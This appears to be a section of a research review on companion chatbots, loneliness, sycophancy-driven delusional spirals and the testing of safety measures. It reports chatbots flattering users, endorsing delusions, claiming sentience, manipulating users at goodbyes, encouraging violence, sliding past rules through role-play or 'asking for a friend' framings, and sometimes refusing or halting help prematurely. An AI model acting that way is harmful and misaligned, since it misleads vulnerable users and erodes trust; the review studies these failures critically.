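Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with other people in person mainly explains this association. They calculated the effect of this route by multiplying two links. For intensity of use, people one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 more well-being:

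−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The results for companionship and confiding were also about −0.02. The researchers separately estimated how early engagement was related to later well-being through continued engagement, and those figures were −0.02 to −0.03. All of these figures are very small, since a difference of 0.02 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile of well-being to the 49th.

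The word "mainly" is also too strong. After the researchers adjusted for time with other people, an association of −0.05 to −0.06 remained between engagement and well-being. That is more than twice as large as the part they attribute to displacement, though it is less certain and could be zero. Something other than lost time with people may therefore explain more of the association.

The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being. They therefore cannot tell whether people saw their friends less because they were talking to characters, or talked to characters because they had fewer friends to see. To show that chatbot use displaced time with other people, they would need to know how much time each person spent with others at the start.

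Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. At the start, those who later returned had used chatbots less intensively and had been less happy than those who did not return. The researchers adjusted for such differences statistically, but they could not adjust for anything they had not measured. They also sampled only people who already used Character.AI, so they could not determine how those people would have fared if they had never started.

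For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed a broader group of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the surveys were four months apart, that 979 people completed all four, and that 26% to 30% used chatbots socially at any one time.

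The answer depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. When they used one question about emotional isolation, isolated people later used chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated later, as would happen in a vicious circle. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, poorly connected people still turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection.

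Both measures therefore suggest that lonely people seek out chatbots, but only one suggests that chatbots then make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. A bad week is also more likely to affect the answer to a single question, but a measure that changes slowly could miss real harm over four months.

### How far the results fit together

Differences in study length explain much of the apparent conflict. Talking to a companion every evening can ease a woman's loneliness for a while without changing how many friends she has, so she may be just as lonely at the end of the month. That fits the immediate relief in the week-long experiment and the lack of any overall effect in the three-week Replika trial. If the relief also made her less inclined to call a friend, she might be slightly worse off after a year. The year-long studies are consistent with this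 last possibility but do not establish it.

The amount of use also matters. Participants in the trials were asked to use a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day, while Character.AI's users reportedly spent more than two hours a day on the app. Ten minutes takes little time away from other activities, so the trials provide little evidence about people who talk to a character for hours at night.

The effect probably also depends on the user, though the evidence for this is weaker. The trials recruited mostly ordinary adults, few of whom had sought out a companion. People who choose one may benefit more because they lack company, but they may also be at greater risk because they have fewer relationships to fall back on. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that vulnerable people responded differently, but their Replika group included only 31 such people.

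People who are less lonely can also be more dependent on chatbots. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", companion chatbot users who were less lonely than others but showed more signs of problematic use. If researchers measured only loneliness, these users would appear to be doing well.

Some users almost certainly become dependent, since many describe it themselves. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. They classified 176 posts as mainly about addiction, dependence or the displacement of relationships, and another 153 as about relapse, recovery and support. People join such forums because they are worried or struggling, so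 these numbers don't measure how common dependence is among all users.

### What is known about minors

None of these trials appears to have included anyone under 18, although most of the proposed laws concern minors. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, which De Freitas summarises, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had chosen an AI companion over a real person for an important or serious conversation. The survey does not show whether these conversations replaced human contact, because those teenagers might otherwise have talked to a parent or kept silent. It also found that 18% used companions to practise social interactions, which could lead to more contact with people.

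*I am here for you* (2025) found that a chatbot with a warm, personal style appeals most to adolescents who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that anxious and depressed Chinese adolescents were more likely to become dependent on AI later.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions about teenagers and companion chatbots. The posts describe comfort and a chance to explore identity or rehearse relationships, but also attachment, time taken from friends, and trouble at school. These posts help researchers decide what to measure, but they cannot show how often these things happen or what the teenagers would have done without a chatbot.

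Results for adults may overstate or understate the effects on teenagers. A 40-year-old who spends a month talking to a chatbot probably keeps her existing friends. A 14-year-old is still learning how to make friends, so losing practice could harm him more. But he may also see classmates at school every day, which would limit how far a chatbot could isolate him.

### The trial that would settle the matter

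The most useful trial would apply Zhao and colleagues' method to the population Zhang and colleagues studied. Researchers would recruit regular users of companion apps and randomly assign them to continue as before, cut down to a few minutes a day, or stop. Participants assigned to cut down or stop would need to do so gradually, because suddenly losing a companion can itself cause distress. The trial should last at least six months and record how much time participants spend with other people from the start, preferably through short daily surveys.

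A second trial should recruit people who want a chatbot companion but have not yet used one. Some would get one immediately, some would get a human texting partner, and the rest would wait. Both trials are necessary because stopping may not reverse the effects of starting. For example, someone who has drifted away from friends over two years may not regain those friendships after deleting the app.

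Such trials would have to be larger than most of those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a simple comparison of two groups needs this many people in each:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 1,570

That is about 3,100 people for two groups, or roughly 4,700 if a third drop out. Measuring loneliness several times would reduce the number. Testing whether lonely users respond differently would increase it, perhaps fourfold.

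Researchers could recruit families whose teenagers already use a chatbot companion and randomly assign some of the teenagers a daily time limit. This would avoid the ethical problem of giving children a companion that might harm them. If the teenagers with limits saw more of their friends and felt less lonely, that would be direct evidence that the chatbot had been displacing time with friends. If they spent the extra time watching videos alone, the limit would have achieved little.

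## Is the harm built into how chatbots are designed?

Companies largely choose how their chatbots respond to someone who is losing touch with reality. When researchers give different models the same delusional conversations, some endorse the delusion in more than half of their replies and others almost never do. But even the best models show some of the behaviour that worries psychiatrists, and differences in replies do not by themselves show that more people fall ill using some models than others.

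Critics suspect five design features of contributing to harm: sycophancy, memory that lasts across chats, claims to have feelings, attempts to prolong a conversation, and safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows.

### How agreement can build a false belief

A hypothetical user, Ruth, is a bookkeeper who has slept badly since her father died. She tells a chatbot that she keeps seeing 417, his old house number, on receipts and buses. The chatbot calls this a striking pattern and praises her for noticing. The next day she has seen it twice more, and the chatbot suggests some people would take it as a message. She starts looking for the number and finds it eleven times in a day. The chatbot puts the sightings in a table and says chance seems an unlikely explanation. When she says her sister thinks she is overtired, it replies that not everyone is ready to see such things. By the fifth conversation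 she is asking what her father wants her to do at 4:17 in the morning, and the chatbot helps her plan it.

The chatbot never said outright that her father was sending messages, but its suggestion on the second day became a premise on the third. She saw the number more often because she was looking for it. At any stage, the chatbot could have explained that people notice a number more once it matters to them, and asked how she was sleeping. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which simulates such conversations, describes a similar course in which the user looks for patterns and seeks validation, then the belief hardens and the chatbot becomes the user's only confidant.

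A little arithmetic shows why agreement is so persuasive. Suppose Ruth at first gives her idea a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19. She assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, each agreement then doubles the odds. After five agreements they are:

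(1 ÷ 19) × 2⁵ = 32 ÷ 19, which is a probability of 32 ÷ 51 ≈ 63%

Ruth reasons correctly from a mistaken belief about the chatbot. If it would have agreed with whatever she said, its agreement isn't evidence, and her confidence should still be 5%.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of conversations between a user and a chatbot. In its simulations, sycophancy could make even a perfectly rational user confident of something false. This still happened when the chatbot could not invent facts, and when the user knew it might be sycophantic. A chatbot that states only truths can still pick the ones that suit the user, and a user who suspects flattery will still give agreement some weight. The simulations show that sycophancy can in principle be enough to produce false confidence,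 but not how often real people reason this way.

### Sycophancy in ordinary quarrels

The best experiments on sycophancy concern everyday conflicts, not delusions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed a user's actions. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts in which the forum had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of potentially harmful ones, including lying and forging a signature.

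The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than those who talked to a version that disapproved of what they had done. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the two experiments that used imagined conflicts, the effects were larger, and neither a warm tone nor telling participants that the advice came from a person rather than an AI had a significant effect on either outcome.

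All three experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so disapproving replies may have caused part of the gap by making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions after a single conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. Still, the effects held after they adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, which suggests that sycophancy can sway people who are not especially vulnerable.

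Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher. A company that trains its model on users' ratings may therefore make it more sycophantic without intending to.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. A week later, the company published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described what had gone wrong.

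Reinforcement learning scores a model's replies on several measures, called reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. On 27 April it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy in future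 and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

The episode is strong evidence that training choices can quickly make a chatbot more sycophantic. It explains much less of the alleged harm, because the faulty version was in general use for only a few days, while most of the dated accounts that the Human Line Project collected place the start of the harm between April and September. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of GPT-4o, the original release from May 2024, and found that it also responded dangerously to delusional users.

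GPT-4o proved hard to withdraw. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying customers asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February 2026, it said that 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is probably hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions.

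OpenAI responded to this demand by giving later models more personality and letting users adjust how warm the models sound. This doesn't have to make them too agreeable again, because a chatbot can be warm and still disagree. But some customers want more than accurate answers, and a company that ignores them may lose them to a competitor.

### What 19 users' conversations contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. These logs, mostly of chats with GPT-4o, are much fuller than the excerpts in lawsuits.

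The researchers, led from Stanford University, could not read every message closely, so they read samples and defined 28 things a message might contain, such as a claim by the chatbot to be conscious. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each definition, with the three previous messages as context. They usually counted a score of at least 7 as a match.

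To check the results, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. Gemini agreed with their majority view 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the researchers. Agreement was much lower for some labels. The researchers also read every message that Gemini had marked as expressing the user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They kept 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. This review removed false alarms but could not recover messages that Gemini had missed.

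The chatbots flattered or validated the user in over 80% of their messages, although Moore and colleagues also give a figure of over 70%, perhaps because they averaged across users instead of pooling all the messages. Both figures include fairly innocent behaviour, such as summarising what the user had said, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of messages. More worryingly, they gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5%. In 21.2%, they claimed or implied that they were sentient.

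When users voiced suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases (about 27 of 82 messages) and discouraged them in only 16.7%. A few people probably account for most of those 27 messages. One passage puts encouragement at 17%, apparently confusing it with the figure for discouragement.

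The study has no comparison group. The researchers recruited people who felt harmed and excluded logs that showed no delusions. GPT-4o may have flattered millions of contented users just as often, in which case flattery alone could not explain why these 19 people were harmed. The logs are good evidence of what chatbots wrote to people in serious trouble, but they do much less to establish what caused that trouble.

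*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same logs to examine how users and chatbots influenced each other. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the conversations much better than one in which influence came mainly from the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on them lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages also had a strong, steady influence on its later ones, much as a guess became a premise in Ruth's conversations. However, the model infers influence from the order and content of messages, so an illness that was getting worse for other reasons could produce some of the same patterns.

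### Claims to feel, and difficult goodbyes

Many novels and films feature machines that become conscious and fall in love, and language models learn from a great deal of such writing. If a user tells a chatbot he loves it and asks whether it is secretly alive, its reply is likely to resemble a scene from one of those stories. In the 19 users' logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in its next few messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. One person started writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

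Such claims could do harm by persuading users that the chatbot is conscious. A user who believes this may trust its opinions more, feel guilty about leaving it alone, and come to think the company is holding it captive. Moore and colleagues found that users often feared that "their" chatbot would be erased, and that this fear seemed to contribute to delusions about AI developers.

After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was also, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages. Affection could be keeping people talking, but someone who is already absorbed will both write more affectionately and stay longer, so the figure does not show that the chatbots were prolonging the conversations.

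A chatbot's response when the user tries to leave is more revealing. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025), which Moore and colleagues cite, found that companion apps used manipulative tactics at that moment. For example, if a user writes that she is going to bed, her companion might reply that it will be lonely without her or that it was just about to tell her a secret.

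A chatbot can give a clingy reply to a goodbye without being instructed to keep users online. A model playing a needy boyfriend may do so because needy boyfriends in fiction talk that way. But the company chose to offer the character, and it could find the problem by typing "goodnight" a few hundred times and reading the answers, which makes clingy goodbyes one of the easier features to change.

### How newer models compare

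*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the chat logs of 18 users to test other models. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long. At each user message, they gave the tested model the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours. The table gives some of the results as percentages of replies. Each column uses stretches the researchers chose for that behaviour.

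| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Assisted violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 14.6 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 3.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 6.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 14.9 | 37.4 |

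The strongest evidence that design matters is that models responded differently to the same conversations. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-5.4 hardly ever did. Newer models are not always better, since Grok 4.20 is much newer than GPT-4o but did worse on three of the four measures.

The scores for the original chatbots are high partly because the researchers picked stretches of conversation in which those chatbots had shown the behaviour. The test may understate the danger in real use, since it left out memory and the system prompts that apps add. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that almost all such tests call models through the API, although most people talk to chatbots through an app. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour other OpenAI models, but in an earlier check it matched human labels about as well as Gemini did.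 Companies have released newer models since the test.

Role-play lets models bypass their own rules. When a user raised AI sentience, the Chinese model Qwen3.5 wrote in its reasoning, before answering, that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love. That reply might suit a novelist, but a user who has stopped treating the story as fiction could take it as confirmation that the model is alive.

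Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, tested how soon models respond to signs that a user is unwell. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imaginary month, from a stressed and isolated man who gradually became psychotic. Psychology students rated the replies. Claude Sonnet 4 never treated his beliefs as possible symptoms, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on the sixth day. Because Anthropic developed both models, the difference again suggests that developers can change this behaviour.

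A chatbot can be too cautious. On 28 of the 30 days, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the man to limit or stop using it. It began on the third day, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature. The two versions of GPT-5.1 eventually recognised his condition and comforted him, but never suggested that he step away from the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues warn that suddenly ending a conversation may also do harm, since patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends prematurely. Sterna and colleagues ran the script once per model and never adapted it to the replies, so their study cannot show which approach would have helped the man.

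### Memory and long conversations

The first version of ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, so it soon could no longer use the start of a conversation. Some newer models can take in hundreds of thousands. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If those replies have treated a delusion as fact for 200 messages, the next one is more likely to do the same. People who want forbidden information exploit this by starting with harmless requests and escalating slowly. Someone with a growing delusion may escalate in the same way without meaning to.

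Memory carries the problem into new chats. If Ruth asks about the number 417 in a new conversation, she might get a sceptical answer unless the app has passed the model a saved memory that 417 is how her father contacts her. OpenAI said after the April episode that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Turning memory off would not stop a determined user. One person in the logs had a chatbot describe its own personality, then pasted the description into one new conversation after another.

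A model's safeguards can hold up through a long conversation. Nicholls and colleagues created a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They tested five models with the full conversation, with only the first 50 turns and with none of it, using the same test messages each time. With more history, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond more dangerously, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. These two models often took responsibility for the earlier replies so that Lee would not feel betrayed when they changed course.

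OpenAI's tests also suggest that developers can reduce the problem. According to Morrin and colleagues, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies about suicide and self-harm as conversations approached 40 turns, while the October version was more consistent. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that adjusting a chatbot's replies when the user's messages showed signs of delusion substantially weakened the escalation.

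Results from real conversations are less reassuring. On *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies when it saw only the usual short stretch of conversation, and in 41.1% when it also saw the preceding 350 messages. Lee's history may have been easier to handle because it ended in an unmistakable delusion. Real users mix strange beliefs with recipes, work problems and jokes, which can make the danger harder to detect.

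### Separating the design from the user

Any machine that converses fluently probably carries some risk. People respond socially to computers with even slight human traits. Even GPT-5.4 used mystical or science-fiction language about awakening or consciousness in 41.1% of its replies to conversations on those themes. Nobody has measured how much harm would remain if every company matched the safest model.

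An experiment could compare both chatbot designs and kinds of user. Researchers would recruit some people who are prone to unusual beliefs but not currently ill, and some who are not prone to them. They would randomly assign half of each group to a popular chatbot and half to a version trained to question doubtful claims. Participants would discuss an idea they only half believed, then report how certain they were of it, and do so again a month later. Clinicians would need to watch for signs of illness and stop the conversations if necessary.

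If design matters for everyone, people in both groups should become more certain with the popular chatbot than with the questioning one. If only vulnerability matters, the prone group should become more certain with either version. If the two combine, the gap between the versions should be widest in the prone group. Cheng and colleagues' experiments already point to some effect on ordinary people, but that effect was feeling justified in a quarrel, which is very different from having a delusion.

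Researchers also need chat logs from people who used the same models for as many hours and came to no harm. If the chatbots flattered these unharmed users just as much, something about the harmed users or what they talked about must partly explain the 19 cases. If the harmed users were flattered more, researchers could check whether the flattery increased before their beliefs became extreme or only afterwards.

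OpenAI may already hold some of the most useful data. Before it released the April 2025 update to everyone, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared them with others. If it chose them at random, as companies usually do in such trials, this was a true experiment. The trial was probably too small and too short to detect a change in hospital admissions, but it could still show whether users of the sycophantic version became angrier, talked for longer or wrote more about having a special mission. OpenAI did not report any such comparison in its account of the episode.

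## Do the proposed safeguards work, and do they reach the people harmed?

The large companies' own apps now usually refuse the most dangerous questions about suicide. Safeguards that depend on noticing a hint, recognising that a user is a child or alerting another person have done much worse in tests. Nearly all the tests measure what a chatbot or company does, so they cannot show whether users are safer.

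### The same model in an app and through the API

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models answer questions about suicide inside and outside their makers' own apps. In March 2026, a team led from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked each model 30 questions that 13 clinicians had graded by how dangerous a direct answer would be. They asked each question 100 times in the company's web app and 100 times through the API, which produced 30,000 replies. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then judged whether each reply gave specific information or guidance on the question. Its verdicts matched those of human raters in 96.3% of a sample of 300.

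In the apps, 4.6% of replies to very-high-risk questions were direct answers, compared with 24.8% through the API. For high-risk questions, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. These are averages, and the models differed widely. The table gives the percentage of direct answers to the six very-high-risk questions, calculated from the study's results for each question.

| Model | In the company's app | Through the API |
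|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (ChatGPT) | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.3 | 15.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.2 | 16.7 |

Most of the gap between the apps and the API comes from Claude and Grok, so the filters and instructions in those two apps probably provide much of their protection. ChatGPT did slightly worse in its app than through the API, and Gemini did about the same in both. Even through the API, no model gave a direct answer to three of the six questions, which suggests that training alone had made the models somewhat cautious.

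A direct answer can be helpful. In one of the 30 questions, a person having suicidal thoughts asks for advice, and a good reply tells them plainly whom to call and what to do. Grok answered this question directly all 100 times through the API and never in its app, though the app may still have shown a hotline, because the researchers counted a referral alone as indirect. Among the direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions, 67.5% also mentioned a crisis service or a mental health professional. The study is therefore a better measure of how often safeguards step in than of how often they help. It is most informative on the very-high-risk questions, which concern how lethal an attempt would be, because a direct answer to those is hard to defend.

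The gap matters most for companies that build on someone else's model. Cantor and colleagues gave the models no system prompt when they used the API, so an app with careful instructions would probably do better than the API figures. But a small companion app may have no clinician to write those instructions. The researchers give the example of a child who tells a video game character about suicidal thoughts when the game's developer has not planned for it. A regulator who tested only ChatGPT and Gemini would miss that game. The CHATBOT Act as introduced might not cover the game either, because it applies only to chatbots that are the main function of a site or app.

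### Hints and hotline numbers

All 30 questions were single, plainly worded messages, but people in danger are often less clear. In the review by Zuromski and colleagues at Crisis Text Line, chatbots did best when the risk was obviously low or high, and worse in between. In one study, messages mentioned a setback such as losing a job, then asked a factual question that could help someone plan a suicide. The chatbots replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time. In another, researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea.

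Teenagers often reveal such thoughts a little at a time, and chatbots tend to miss warning signs spread over several messages. In tests with simulated teenagers, companion chatbots have usually done worse than general assistants. When a chatbot refused a question, some testers got an answer just by saying they were asking for a friend or a school presentation. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in teenagers.

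Chatbots can also be too cautious. Some have refused to explain what suicide is, and in one study only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice.

Most tests count a chatbot's reply as a success if it gives a hotline number, although nobody knows how often people call. In a review, Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. The reviewers work for a crisis line, so they have no obvious reason to play down its usefulness. They found no research on whether young people follow such referrals.

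### The "unacceptable risk" rating

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens with a package of safeguards in August 2026. Common Sense Media's report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares the chatbot before and after the launch. Testers posing as teenagers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a named kind of professional.

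After the launch, ChatGPT named a hotline in 23% of its replies to those 201 prompts, down from 33%. The share of replies with any crisis resource fell from 77% to 74%. Hotline referrals fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for depression. But ChatGPT encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult in 94% of replies, up from 87%, which may help many teenagers more than a phone number would.

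The new version also ended 2% of its replies to these prompts with a question, down from 28% before the launch. One tester wrote that a friend had sent a picture of an injury, said goodbye and stopped answering, a situation in which a counsellor would want to know at once where the friend was.

The group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The group requires a crisis referral in at least 95% of the cases that call for one, and ChatGPT missed that standard for suicide and self-harm, for psychosis and mania, and for eating disorders. However, ChatGPT generally refused to engage in sexual role-play or to provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and the clinicians judged much of what it wrote in crises to be sound.

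Common Sense Media acknowledges that its before-and-after comparison does not prove the new teenage settings caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The group also did not measure how often its raters agreed.

### Alerts that did not arrive

The dispute with OpenAI is mostly about the alerts that ChatGPT is meant to send to parents. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts, then had testers talk explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour. None of the parents' accounts received an alert. Two accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts. The two alerts sent before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious message, and the two sent after it came within an hour. None of the four gave the time of the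 conversation, so a parent would not know whether it had happened an hour or a day earlier.

OpenAI objected that the testers had not waited long enough. Its spokesman said the link between a parent's and a teenager's account takes several hours to become active, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that the company told the Associated Press most of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for longer than the roughly three hours required and still produced nothing, but it did not say how many.

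OpenAI's objection considerably weakens this part of the test. The group concluded that alerts depend on weeks of worrying messages, but the accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for weeks, and either could explain the alerts. The objection does not affect the results on crisis replies, which do not depend on a parent's account. The waiting period after accounts are linked is also a problem, because a mother who links them the evening she becomes worried may get no alerts that night. OpenAI added the waiting period to its help page only after reviewing a draft of the assessment.

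ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, which would tend to discourage a harsh verdict. The group might also lean towards a harsh verdict because it campaigns for stricter rules, so its prompts and percentages are more useful than the label it chose.

Other parental controls worked only if teenagers did not try to get around them. Quiet Hours blocked the app until testers changed the device's time zone. Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is meant to tutor rather than give answers, ended when a tester deleted a short tag from the message box. Consumer Reports adds that a teenager can open a second account with another email address or use ChatGPT without logging in.

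Faster alerts are possible. Common Sense Media reports that when it tested mental health apps made for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. But Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that AI therapy apps were often no safer than general chatbots, and that the safer ones involved licensed professionals.

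### Notices and breaks

Several bills would require a notice that the chatbot is not human. Such a notice might have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, the confused 76-year-old who chatted with a Meta chatbot that repeatedly told him it was real. It would do less for someone who believes the chatbot is a conscious machine, the most common delusion in the accounts the Human Line Project collected. Jonathan Gavalas allegedly believed he was freeing a sentient AI wife. Google responded that Gemini had said it was an AI, but that does not contradict his alleged belief.

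A notice that the chatbot is an AI also probably won't make its flattery less persuasive. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice had much the same effect whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. The chatbot's later messages may also undermine the notice. ChatGPT for Teens told testers that it had no feelings, but it also named a favourite colour and said it liked their conversations. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

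Common Sense Media's testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat, not the time a teenager spends in the app. A teenager who opens a new chat for each subject might never see one. The test does not show whether teenagers who see a reminder take a break.

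A hard limit on conversation length could do more than a reminder. It would make the user stop and clear the long history that can weaken a model's safeguards, but an app that reloads the same material from memory would lose some of this benefit. A limit could also cut someone off during a crisis, so it would need an exception or a way to transfer the user to a person.

### Guessing a user's age

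Safeguards for children work only if the company knows which users are children. Asking for a date of birth fails, since many younger children use chatbots meant for teenagers. OpenAI's age prediction is meant to catch children who give a false age. Common Sense Media tested it with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

For seven days the testers posed as young adolescents. They told ChatGPT they were 13 and sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version. A parent who saw those replies might reasonably assume the protections were on.

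The test cannot establish an error rate because it used few accounts and the people typing were not children. The accounts were also new, and OpenAI considers an account's age and pattern of use, so prediction may work better on a real 13-year-old who has used ChatGPT for months. Still, a system that ignores a user's statement that he is 13 misses one of the strongest clues to his age. The SAFE KIDS Act would require a company with conflicting information about a user's age to use the lower one, which would have caught these accounts.

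An age estimator set to catch more children also misclassifies more adults. More than 100 million American adults use ChatGPT, so an estimator that wrongly treated 2% of them as minors would restrict more than 2 million people until they proved their age. Checking identity documents would reduce both kinds of error, but with the loss of privacy that opponents describe. Legislators choosing between the methods would need to know how many children each one misses and how many adults it wrongly restricts. OpenAI published neither figure when it announced its system.

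### Human review and false alarms

Many people want a human to step in when a chat turns dangerous. In the second phase of Glasner and colleagues' trial of Sona, a mental health chatbot, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety used the app for 30 days. The app alerted a team of counsellors if a participant's questionnaire answers or conversations suggested a suicide risk.

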